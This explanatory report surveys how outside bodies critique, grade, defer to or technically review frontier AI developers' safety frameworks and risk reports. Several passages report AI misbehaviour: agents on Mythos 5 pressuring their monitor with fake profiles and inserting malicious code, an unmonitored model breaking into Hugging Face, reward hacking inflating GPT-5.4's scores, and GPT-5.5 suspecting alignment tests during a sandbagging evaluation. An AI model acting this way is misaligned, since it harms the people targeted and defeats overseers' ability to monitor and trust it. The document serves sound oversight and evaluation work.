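# How outside researchers and advocates review the safety plans of frontier AI developers

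## What safety plans are and how outsiders respond to them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three accept that such models could contribute to disasters, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control, and they publish documents, loosely called safety plans, about how they intend to prevent this. Researchers, non-profit evaluators, government institutes and campaigners read these plans and respond in different ways. Some criticise them in public, some trust the developer's judgement, some check its reasoning claim by claim, and others refuse to review a plan on the developer's terms.

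These outsiders rarely have a vote on developers' safety decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. An outsider who wants a different outcome has to persuade these people, pressure them publicly, or get a law passed that binds them.

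### The four kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections. OpenAI has two. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected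 systems without a person guiding each step. Readers can use a framework to check whether the developer set its thresholds in advance and, later, whether it kept to them. It is harder to tell whether the thresholds are in the right place, since OpenAI itself decides what counts as sufficient.

A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its current models pose. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides the company's case on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) into eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its list of threats is sufficient. This structure lets readers judge whether the evidence for each claim is good enough. In a section on limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that its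 models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Risk reports are always slightly out of date when they are published. Anthropic published this one on 14 August, and it covers events up to 15 July.

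A developer publishes a system card with a new model to report which tests it ran, how the model scored, what safeguards are in place, and how close the developer thinks the model is to a threshold. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its log of policy changes that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Each card covers one release, so a reader who wants to know the combined risk from everything a company runs, including powerful models that only its own staff use, needs a risk report.

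The safety case is the most demanding of the four. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A risk report can conclude that risk is high, whereas a safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe enough for a given use, and the developer has to justify it. Readers can trace that conclusion through each supporting claim to the evidence and look for a step that fails. Aviation and nuclear power have long used such arguments, but AI developers are only beginning to. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.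 It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offered initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practice and the investigation of incidents.

### From one framework to twelve, and the position in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea of the safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit that same month, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI still credits METR's proposal in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it explains how its practices fit new legal requirements.

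The twelve policies differ a good deal in what they promise. METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and provisions for updating the policy in all twelve. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who compared the three best-known frameworks in *I read every major AI lab’s safety plan* (2024), argued that they were not really plans, because a plan would name the tests and their dates, the score that triggers a response, the response itself, and the evidence that both the tests and the response work. She found few concrete "ifs" or "thens", though she was glad the frameworks existed.

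Anthropic has since moved further from fixed commitments. Until February 2026, it promised to bring its own models' risk down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its policy separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry but cannot promise to do alone. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The research organisation GovAI was less critical, arguing in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice.

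Anthropic replaced its old commitments partly with public goals that have dates. One goal was to build an internal method for breaking its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company marked this goal complete in October, ahead of its January 2027 target. Anyone can check the dates, but the finding that the method beat the bounty participants is Anthropic's own.

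Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July, was still the current version on the company's policy page on 2 December 2026. It requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, can request a review in other cases. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request one for the August report, and he thought it should next time.

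OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but two weeks later it applied the existing thresholds to Astra. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged it an improvement overall, but found that the new section on governance was thin and that the framework still relied on the company's internal judgement.

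### The main outside bodies

- METR, besides proposing the first frameworks, runs its own tests of how well AI models work autonomously and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments.
- Apollo Research, a British evaluator, studies scheming, in which an AI system hides its true abilities and objectives while covertly pursuing goals of its own. It set out how a developer might argue against that danger in *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024).
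- SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well developers manage risk.
- The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, campaigns against the race to build ever more powerful AI and grades developers on public scorecards.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models itself and does research on safety cases, including Hilton, Buhl and colleagues' *Safety Cases*.
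- Campaign groups such as PauseAI want governments to stop frontier development, and spend most of their effort on protest and lobbying.

### Three responses to the same report

The main ways of responding are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single invented case. A developer publishes a risk report on a new model and concludes that the risk of the model automating AI research is "very low". Its evidence is a survey of 20 of its researchers, 19 of whom said the model could not replace a junior colleague.

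Public criticism is published judgement of a plan, or of how well the developer follows it, written for readers outside the company. A critic might write that the company wants the world to rely on a poll of its own employees, many of whom own its shares, and call for a delay until there is better evidence. The critic needs only the public report and can respond the day it is published.

Deference means accepting the developer's safety judgement without checking it, in the belief that the developer is better placed to judge. The 20 researchers have used the model for weeks on the work in question, and a reader who defers sees no reason to expect a stranger's guess to be better than theirs. Someone who defers for this reason may still care a great deal about the risk.

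In a detailed technical review, an outsider checks claim by claim whether the evidence and reasoning support the conclusion. The reviewer requests the questionnaire and the individual answers, then asks who picked the 20 respondents and whether the one researcher who said yes had used the model more than the others. The reviewer also asks whether a model that can't replace any junior colleague could still make the whole team three times faster. The reviewer might well agree that the risk is very low but find that the survey doesn't show it, a conclusion that neither the critic nor the deferring reader is in a position to reach.

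In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic inferred this from a narrower claim, that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers, and based that claim primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff. Anthropic relied on the survey because the model had scored too high on most of the relevant tests for them to reveal its limits.

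One organisation can respond in more than one way. When METR publishes an unfavourable finding, the finding is both technical review and public criticism. A campaigner may defer to a developer on biology but criticise it on cybersecurity.

### Checking the argument and investigating the risk

A technical review starts from the developer's argument. In an independent assessment, an outsider investigates the risk directly and might not use the developer's argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, makes much the same distinction in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), calling the two confirmation and robustness.

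Confirmation means examining how the developer did its assessment and whether the results support its conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum describes three forms, each of which would catch a different fault in the staff survey. In replication testing, the outsider repeats the developer's procedure, which here would mean asking the same researchers the same questions and checking whether their answers change. In a methodology review, the outsider would ask whether opinions about replacing a colleague measure the automation of research. In a holistic review, the outsider checks all the reasoning from the 19 answers to the conclusion "very low", looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

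For a robustness assessment, the outsider would replace the survey with another method, perhaps giving the model and a group of junior researchers the same tasks and comparing the results. The Forum also counts adversarial testing as robustness assessment, where the outsider attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would. It lists one more function, supplementation, in which a developer brings in outsiders for expertise or extra labor. A specialist who designs a biology test for the developer may greatly improve the evidence, but someone else still has to check the conclusion.

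A reviewer working within the developer's framework may find every claim in a report well supported and never learn of a danger the developer didn't think to list. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026 that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. One agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person monitoring it. Even a careful reading of Anthropic's documents would not have revealed this. Independent assessments can also mislead, because a reassuring result may only mean that the outsider's tests were too easy or the access too limited.

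The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a critical threshold, and that robustness work might be added as they approach it. That sounds sensible, but the suggestion comes from the companies that would have to grant the access, and it assumes somebody already knows how far a model is from the threshold, which is in dispute in the survey case.

Reviewers often combine a developer's evidence with their own. In its review of the February argument, METR used Anthropic's report and time horizons that METR had estimated itself. A time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete.

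### Four levels of influence

An outsider has influence when a developer changes its documents, tests, safeguards or decisions in a way it otherwise would not have. In the survey case this could happen at four levels:

1. Changed wording: the developer replaces "very low" with "probably low, on limited evidence".
2. Changed tests or analysis: it runs a timed experiment and rewrites its argument around the results.
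3. Changed safeguards: it starts monitoring what the model does inside the company, or restricts which staff can use it.
4. Changed decision to train or release: it postpones the launch or stops the next training run.

Anthropic has documented that outside feedback influenced the wording of its policy. After it published version 3.0, readers pointed out that its threshold for AI speeding up AI research could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress, and added that the substance had not significantly changed. An outside review can also lead mainly to clearer wording. After METR and an internal team reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that its later edits focused on clarifying the existing situation "rather than introducing new safeguards".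 This was partly intentional, since the report described the state of risk as of that summer.

The levels rank changes by how directly they affect what the developer does with its models, which is only a rough guide to importance. The threshold that Anthropic reworded is also one of the two conditions for a required outside review, so changing a few words there could affect whether a review happens.

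Attributing a change to outsiders is harder at the upper levels, because developers have many reasons to act. OpenAI has changed a safeguard and now requires close monitoring of reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which takes roughly 20% extra computing. But Constantin traces the change to a breach in which an unreleased and unmonitored OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic made a change at the highest level on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Timing alone would not show that a campaigner who had demanded a pause the week before had caused it. Better evidence would be a developer naming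 the outsider's finding as its reason, or a draft from before the review to compare with the final version.

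## The case for public criticism

The argument for criticising developers in public rests on two premises. The first is that developers care about their reputations. They compete for a small pool of researchers, many of whom worry about AI risk, and they want regulators to trust them, so a published account of a weak plan or a broken promise harms them. The second is that too few people write such accounts. A careful critique can take weeks of reading, and its author earns little and may give up the chance of a job at the company, while policymakers, investors, customers and the staff of rival companies can all use it for free. In economists' terms, criticism is an under-supplied public good. People who accept both premises conclude that outsiders should grade safety plans, speak up when a developer breaks a commitment, and take their concerns to journalists and policymakers.

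The first premise has some support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. It adds that evaluation can also work without embarrassment, because once one company has made a commitment, its rivals can't easily call the same commitment impractical.

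The second premise holds only for careful criticism. Angry posts about AI companies are plentiful, and some earn their authors a following. Careful criticism, such as the work Stelling and colleagues did at SaferAI, is scarce. They reviewed over 100 pages of company frameworks and published more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions, so anyone who disputes a score can see how the reviewers reached it.

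### Turning a safety framework into a percentage

Graders make a scorecard by marking a plan on separate criteria and adding up the marks. The SaferAI researchers applied 65 criteria to the frameworks of twelve companies. For each criterion, they used a checklist to choose one of seven marks, from 0% if the framework never mentions the matter to 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. They weighted the marks by importance and combined them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions about them. The criteria come from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of practice, and the researchers call them an aspirational benchmark.

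The scores were low. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. METR notes that Cohere's framework emphasises domain-specific risks as well as catastrophic ones, which partly explains its low score.

Under one criterion, the researchers scored each company on whether it commits to pausing development or deployment when it can't show that its safeguards are good enough, and whether it explains how it would do this, including how it would withdraw a model already in use. In its framework at the time, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort. On deployment, it made a weaker promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each got 50%, the highest score on this criterion.

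| Level of the scorecard | Calculation | Points from the promise to stop | Anthropic's full score at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to halt development | researchers' mark | 50 | 50% |
| Putting risk limits into practice | 50 × 20% | 10 | 29% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 10 × 65% | 6.5 | 21% |
| Whole framework | 6.5 × 25% | 1.6 | 34% |

The promise to stop contributed 1.6 of Anthropic's 34 points. After the researchers had finished scoring, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. If the researchers had then given Anthropic zero on this criterion and changed nothing else, its total would have fallen to about 33%, roughly level with OpenAI. Someone who followed only the totals would hardly have noticed the change. The individual scores are far more informative, and SaferAI publishes all 780 of them.

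Several of the frameworks behind these scores are now out of date. Anthropic has replaced version 2.2 of its policy, which the researchers graded, and Google DeepMind has replaced version 3.0 of its framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Meta and xAI have also published or updated fuller frameworks, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

Stelling and colleagues also compare developers with the best practices in their own industry, since developers could fairly complain that nobody should expect a young industry to match aviation. If one company copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion, it would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best existing provisions add up to 75% and the median company scores 20%. G42, an Emirati company, has a risk committee of named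 senior officers, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. These practices are ordinary in other industries, and a developer wouldn't need a research breakthrough to adopt them. But the best provisions for measuring and limiting the risk itself reach only 39%, possibly because good methods don't exist yet.

All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, so they couldn't improve on that criterion by copying one another.

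### Promises and conduct

SaferAI's ratings assume that companies will keep the promises in their frameworks. xAI got 75% for telling the public about its risks, the joint highest mark on that criterion. Yet Stelling and colleagues themselves point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a short form of system card), despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. A company can also keep a promise badly and still get the marks. It might set a capability threshold too high to catch anything, or hire auditors who lack the expertise to find much.

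SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, took account of system cards and research papers. The researchers stopped using these partly because a paper may describe something a company did only once. In 2022, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find flaws nobody has listed. An outsider reading its later framework couldn't tell whether the practice had continued. In a framework, a company at least states what it means to keep doing, and in California a developer that violates its own framework can face a fine.

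Grading the wording also makes it easier to catch a company weakening a promise. The researchers give less credit for "may consider" than for "will", and they rescored frameworks that changed during the review. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind first defined one threshold for AI speeding up AI research with the example of twice the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress. It later replaced this with a comparison to unspecified "historical rates". The researchers found no clear justification for either change.

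These critics accept that a company may have good reasons for revising a framework, and that its practice may be stronger than its text. They ask for change logs with reasons, so that readers can tell whether a change reflects learning or backsliding. Anthropic (2026) now keeps a dated log for its safety goals, where readers can find changes whether or not they agree with them. The company had planned to update Claude's public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. A July entry records that it replaced this plan with a rule tied to the version of the constitution it uses in training.

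Critics can also grade companies on whether they keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded sixteen companies that had signed eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and quoted the original text in each. The commitment on research into societal risks, for example, became four questions, one of which was whether the company takes steps to protect children. For each indicator, they looked for public documents from the company, dated no later than the end of 2024, showing that it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13%, and the average was 53%. Apple had signed only in July 2024, so it had about five months to produce evidence, while OpenAI had seventeen.

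Yes-or-no marking leaves less room for argument about each score, but a company that does the bare minimum gets the same mark as one that does the job thoroughly. It also doesn't solve the problem of private evidence, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. On the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of these companies hardly develop models, and others may have good security that they don't describe.

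Wang and colleagues reply that companies control their own scores because they decide what to publish, and that most could say more without hurting their finances, reputation or security. This seems right for safety research or child protection, but less convincing for programmes that detect insider threats, where a full description could help the insider.

### Grading by panel

Companies graded on their written commitments can raise their scores by writing better ones. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public grading may encourage strong commitments made mainly for reputation. On 16 of their 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers, and they suggest that companies outside that group may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which finished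 third with 24%. People who know the criteria well are better placed to write a framework that meets them, though this doesn't show that G42's score is wrong.

The Future of Life Institute uses a grading method that is harder for companies to tailor their safety plans to. For its July 2026 index, staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, under 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They used public documents, news reports and the companies' answers to a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute set no weights within a domain, so a reviewer who thought one failing outweighed everything else could grade accordingly. It averaged the reviewers' grades into a score for each domain, then averaged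 the six domain scores into an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

The institute publishes the evidence but keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can check the judgement step by step. Readers can't see which reviewer marked a company down, or how far the seven reviewers disagreed.

Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems, was a D+.

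Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C after the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) of December, but its score had only dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, just across the boundary at 2.3. Between the two editions, the institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and the panel had gained a member. We can learn almost nothing about OpenAI from a difference of 0.03. xAI's drop from 1.17 to 0.65 is much harder to dismiss. Anthropic's score has barely changed since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) of July, going from 2.64 to 2.67 to 2.66. Anthropic may not have improved, or reviewers may have come to expect more as models have become more dangerous.

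In the safety frameworks domain, Anthropic's grade rose from a C+ to a B- even though it had just dropped its promise to pause. The reviewers wrote that several leading developers had weakened or voided such promises, and that this "moving goalpost" had undermined safety frameworks generally. The index's first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse the change. Presumably the reviewers thought other parts of the new framework had improved enough to make up for it, but the published grade doesn't show how they weighed the two.

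Journalists seem to have found the criticism more interesting than the average scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened commitments and gave the grades lower down. This fits the argument for publicising broken promises. Readers can understand at once that a company said it would pause and then withdrew that commitment, whereas a score of 2.66 needs explaining.

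Graded companies have objected too. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts. The institute's choice of indicators is also open to criticism. One indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The institute itself campaigns for such a ban, so a company can score lower on that indicator simply by disagreeing with the institute. The effect on any overall grade is probably tiny, because this is one of ten indicators in its domain and reviewers can ignore it.

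The institute concedes that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't grade spending on the protection of model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Its survey gives every company a chance to fill these gaps. Five of the nine replied in 2026. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition, and neither did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. A company that declines to answer has weaker grounds to complain that graders lack information, though it might still have good reasons to keep some of it private.

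Anyone who quotes a score should also say what it measures. An early scorecard from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge gave Google DeepMind 75% on policies the UK government had asked for, with marks taken off because the company hadn't yet published a policy on scaling up its models responsibly. After the company published one, SaferAI gave it 20%. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean anything had got worse, because the Leverhulme Centre was checking answers to a government's questions, while SaferAI was comparing the company's promises with those expected in a nuclear plant.

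### Requests to Anthropic and a letter to Google

Some critics ask for specific changes instead of grading developers. In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the scorecard site AI Lab Watch, published a list of requests in a forum post, *Asks for Anthropic*. He thought Anthropic was the best frontier developer on safety, and he addressed it because it was the most likely to listen. He said a list for any other developer would contain most of the same requests and many more.

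He made about twenty requests. He asked Anthropic to give outside evaluators good access before a release and let them publish their findings, to publish the agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to release everyone from non-disparagement agreements. He also asked for the bug bounty that Anthropic had committed to more than a year earlier. He later marked at least one request, the bug bounty, "Done!"

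That is a modest result, and even the bug bounty is weak evidence that the list worked, since Anthropic had already promised it. But the marks leave out some later changes. Stelling and colleagues found that by 2025 Anthropic's framework promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic's regular risk reports are also close to the quarterly updates Stein-Perlman requested. Outsiders can't tell whether his list contributed to either change.

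Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, replied that many of the requests couldn't be carried out. He wrote that safety cases were a research area less than a year old, and that AI safety had no recognised auditors or audit standards. He asked how a company should choose if dozens of organisations wanted to audit a model, how it would stop privileged access from leaking, and who would decide what the auditors could say. He added that telling Anthropic to do more of something wasn't very useful, because it had generally considered the matter already and chosen what it thought was the best available trade-off. Some of this is now out of date, since METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments, but the questions about choosing auditors and controlling what they publish are still difficult.

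Another commenter was bothered that, several times when they criticised Anthropic, they heard that things would look better if they knew what was happening behind the scenes. That may have been true, but outsiders cannot check it, and the same defence would work equally well for a company that was behaving badly.

In the same discussion, Adam Scholl described Anthropic's safety plan as "periodic vibe checks", which a moderator of the forum thought was unfair. Scholl then explained that testers can't directly measure whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own, so they look for a distant proxy, such as whether it can search a file system for passwords. He also argued that Anthropic's stated response to a worrying result was so heavily qualified that it barely constrained the company. His original phrase was careless and mostly gives Anthropic's staff a reason to stop reading,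 but his explanation was careful enough that the company could answer it by defending its proxies or tightening its language.

Two and a half days after posting, Stein-Perlman added a note saying that the list was fine but that publishing it had been "a poor use of everyone's attention". The public-good argument leaves out this drawback. Every critique takes time from the people who have to answer it, and Hatfield-Dodds mentioned running his public comments past several colleagues before posting them.

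Checking a company's answers takes less effort and can be just as useful, though few people will do it without a reward. When a group of senators sent OpenAI questions about safety, Stein-Perlman compared them with OpenAI's reply and complained in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform* that the company had ignored all the important ones.

The second campaign was about how soon Google should publish safety evaluations after releasing a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an experimental version. It published a short model card about three weeks later, in April, and fuller documentation at the end of that month. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google had promised to be open about how it assesses the risks of its models. In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking this promise. They asked Google to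 count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to commit to a timetable for publishing safety evaluations. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments.

By then the Gemini documents had been out for four months, so the letter could only affect later releases. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework the following month, without what the signatories had asked for. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 25% for public reporting on risks, because it named the capabilities the company tracks but didn't commit to reporting the results in system cards or any other way. The parliamentarians' case was also harder to prove than it should have been, because the Seoul text set no date for publication. That left Google free to argue that an experimental release didn't need a model card yet. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly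 what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

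## The case for deferring to developers

Hardly anyone explicitly argues for deferring to developers. Developers' staff generally say they want outside scrutiny, and outsiders who trust a company seldom publish their reasons. The best case for deference is therefore a reconstruction from remarks people made for narrower purposes, and those people might not accept the whole argument.

The case for deferring to developers has three premises. Developers' staff have evidence that outsiders lack, including training records, logs of how the model behaves inside the company, and the full text of risk reports that the public sees only in part. Outsiders also have less time and expertise, so when they disagree with the staff, they are more likely to be wrong. And because outsiders mostly criticise what companies publish, their criticism does the most harm to the more careful companies and helps the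 less careful ones.

Unlike the other two claims, the claim about careful companies gives outsiders no reason to believe what a developer tells them, because having reckless rivals doesn't make a developer a better judge of its own model. If the claim is true, it only gives outsiders a reason to keep quiet.

Believing a developer is easy to confuse with keeping quiet, because the two look the same from outside. In the invented case of the staff survey, a reader might think the survey proves very little but say nothing, hoping the company will share the questionnaire with her. She hasn't deferred to the company, but others may take her silence for approval, especially if they know she has contacts there. A METR employee raised a similar worry in the comments on Stein-Perlman's forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). METR didn't want to "safety-wash", meaning to improve a developer's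 reputation without making its AI safer. It had tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would speak up about anything really concerning.

### Private evidence and the "fabricated option"

Developers have evidence that outsiders can't see, but a company could show it to a competent reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. If logs and unpublished test results reassure the company's staff, they should also reassure the reviewer. Those who defend deference because of private evidence have to explain why this wouldn't work.

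The same 2024 discussion took place just after Anthropic adopted a more flexible framework that left decisions about safeguards to its own executives. Stein-Perlman thought a more ambitious procedure would include strong third-party auditing. Hatfield-Dodds replied that he knew of no third party who could currently do such an audit, and that METR had disclaimed the role. To him this felt like "a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition". A fabricated option is one that people imagine is available but isn't. He added that Anthropic had committed to asking outside experts for feedback and to funding new evaluators.

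Stein-Perlman objected that METR had been keen to try auditing, but had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and without the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and that Anthropic could fix both problems. The METR employee partly agreed with each side. The employee said METR couldn't promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every top developer, but that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. The employee thought it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that nobody could do anything useful. METR could review a draft framework, work through a checklist of good testing practice, or place an employee inside the company to observe, all of which take much less labour than a full evaluation.

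METR has an interest in more access, but it also admitted its own limits, which makes its account more believable. Hatfield-Dodds seems to have been right that nobody could audit every major release in 2024. That is a reason to start with smaller checks, but it doesn't show that the public should take the company's word in the meantime.

External auditing has since become a more realistic option. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Part of the objection still holds, because the agreement doesn't ensure that there will be competent auditors to hire.

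The Frontier Model Forum takes a softer version of the same position. It recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", to complement internal work rather than replace it. Its reasons are that internal teams know their systems deeply and that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. The Forum stops well short of asking anyone to defer to developers, but in practice developers decide when their judgement needs outside checking and how deep the assessment goes.

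Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy but was speaking for himself, gave another reason for caution in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He called external review "both high-stakes and experimental". A reviewer who was chosen by the company and has seen its secrets has great credibility. If the reviewer is unreasonable, the company has little recourse, because it can't easily argue in public about sensitive details. This is a real drawback, but readers of a company's risk report have the same problem, because they can't argue with evidence they haven't seen. The company also has far more at stake in the report's conclusions than a reviewer does.

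Developers' private evidence also settles less than outsiders may imagine. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Nobody knows the answer to such a question, so outsiders who defer because they assume the staff know it are mistaken.

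### Expertise and the design of tests

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) provides the best technical support for the premise about expertise. Its main point is that a test measures the harness as well as the model. The harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control software that lets the model carry out a task. A model may never finish a long task in a simple harness, yet complete it in one that saves its progress and retries failed steps. Results also depend on the computing budget. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget for a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

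OpenAI asks evaluators to say which claim they are testing, because each needs a different setup:

- To find out what a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build.
- To compare models, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use a shared harness or a standard set of them.
- To test safeguards, the evaluator should mount the strongest attack that the relevant kind of adversary could manage.

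Evaluators should then check whether something distorted the score. The model may have seen the answers in training, refused to try, or deliberately underperformed. The task may be impossible. Or the model may have found a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers discounted successes that came from reward hacking.

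An outsider who misses any of this can be badly wrong, and the developer usually knows best how to get the most out of its own model. OpenAI still supports outside evaluation. It now advises evaluators on drawing out a model's full abilities, and since GPT-5 it has let METR and Apollo Research see records of the models' reasoning. Apollo used that access in a test of whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose to avoid being retrained or blocked from release. The model answered correctly, but Apollo found that in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control condition. This makes the good behaviour less reassuring.

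Developers also don't always use the expertise they have. In the 2024 update discussed in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. An employee explained that the model was so far below the thresholds that better technique wouldn't have pushed it over them. That may well be right, but an outsider who assumed that Anthropic's tests were state of the art would have been mistaken.

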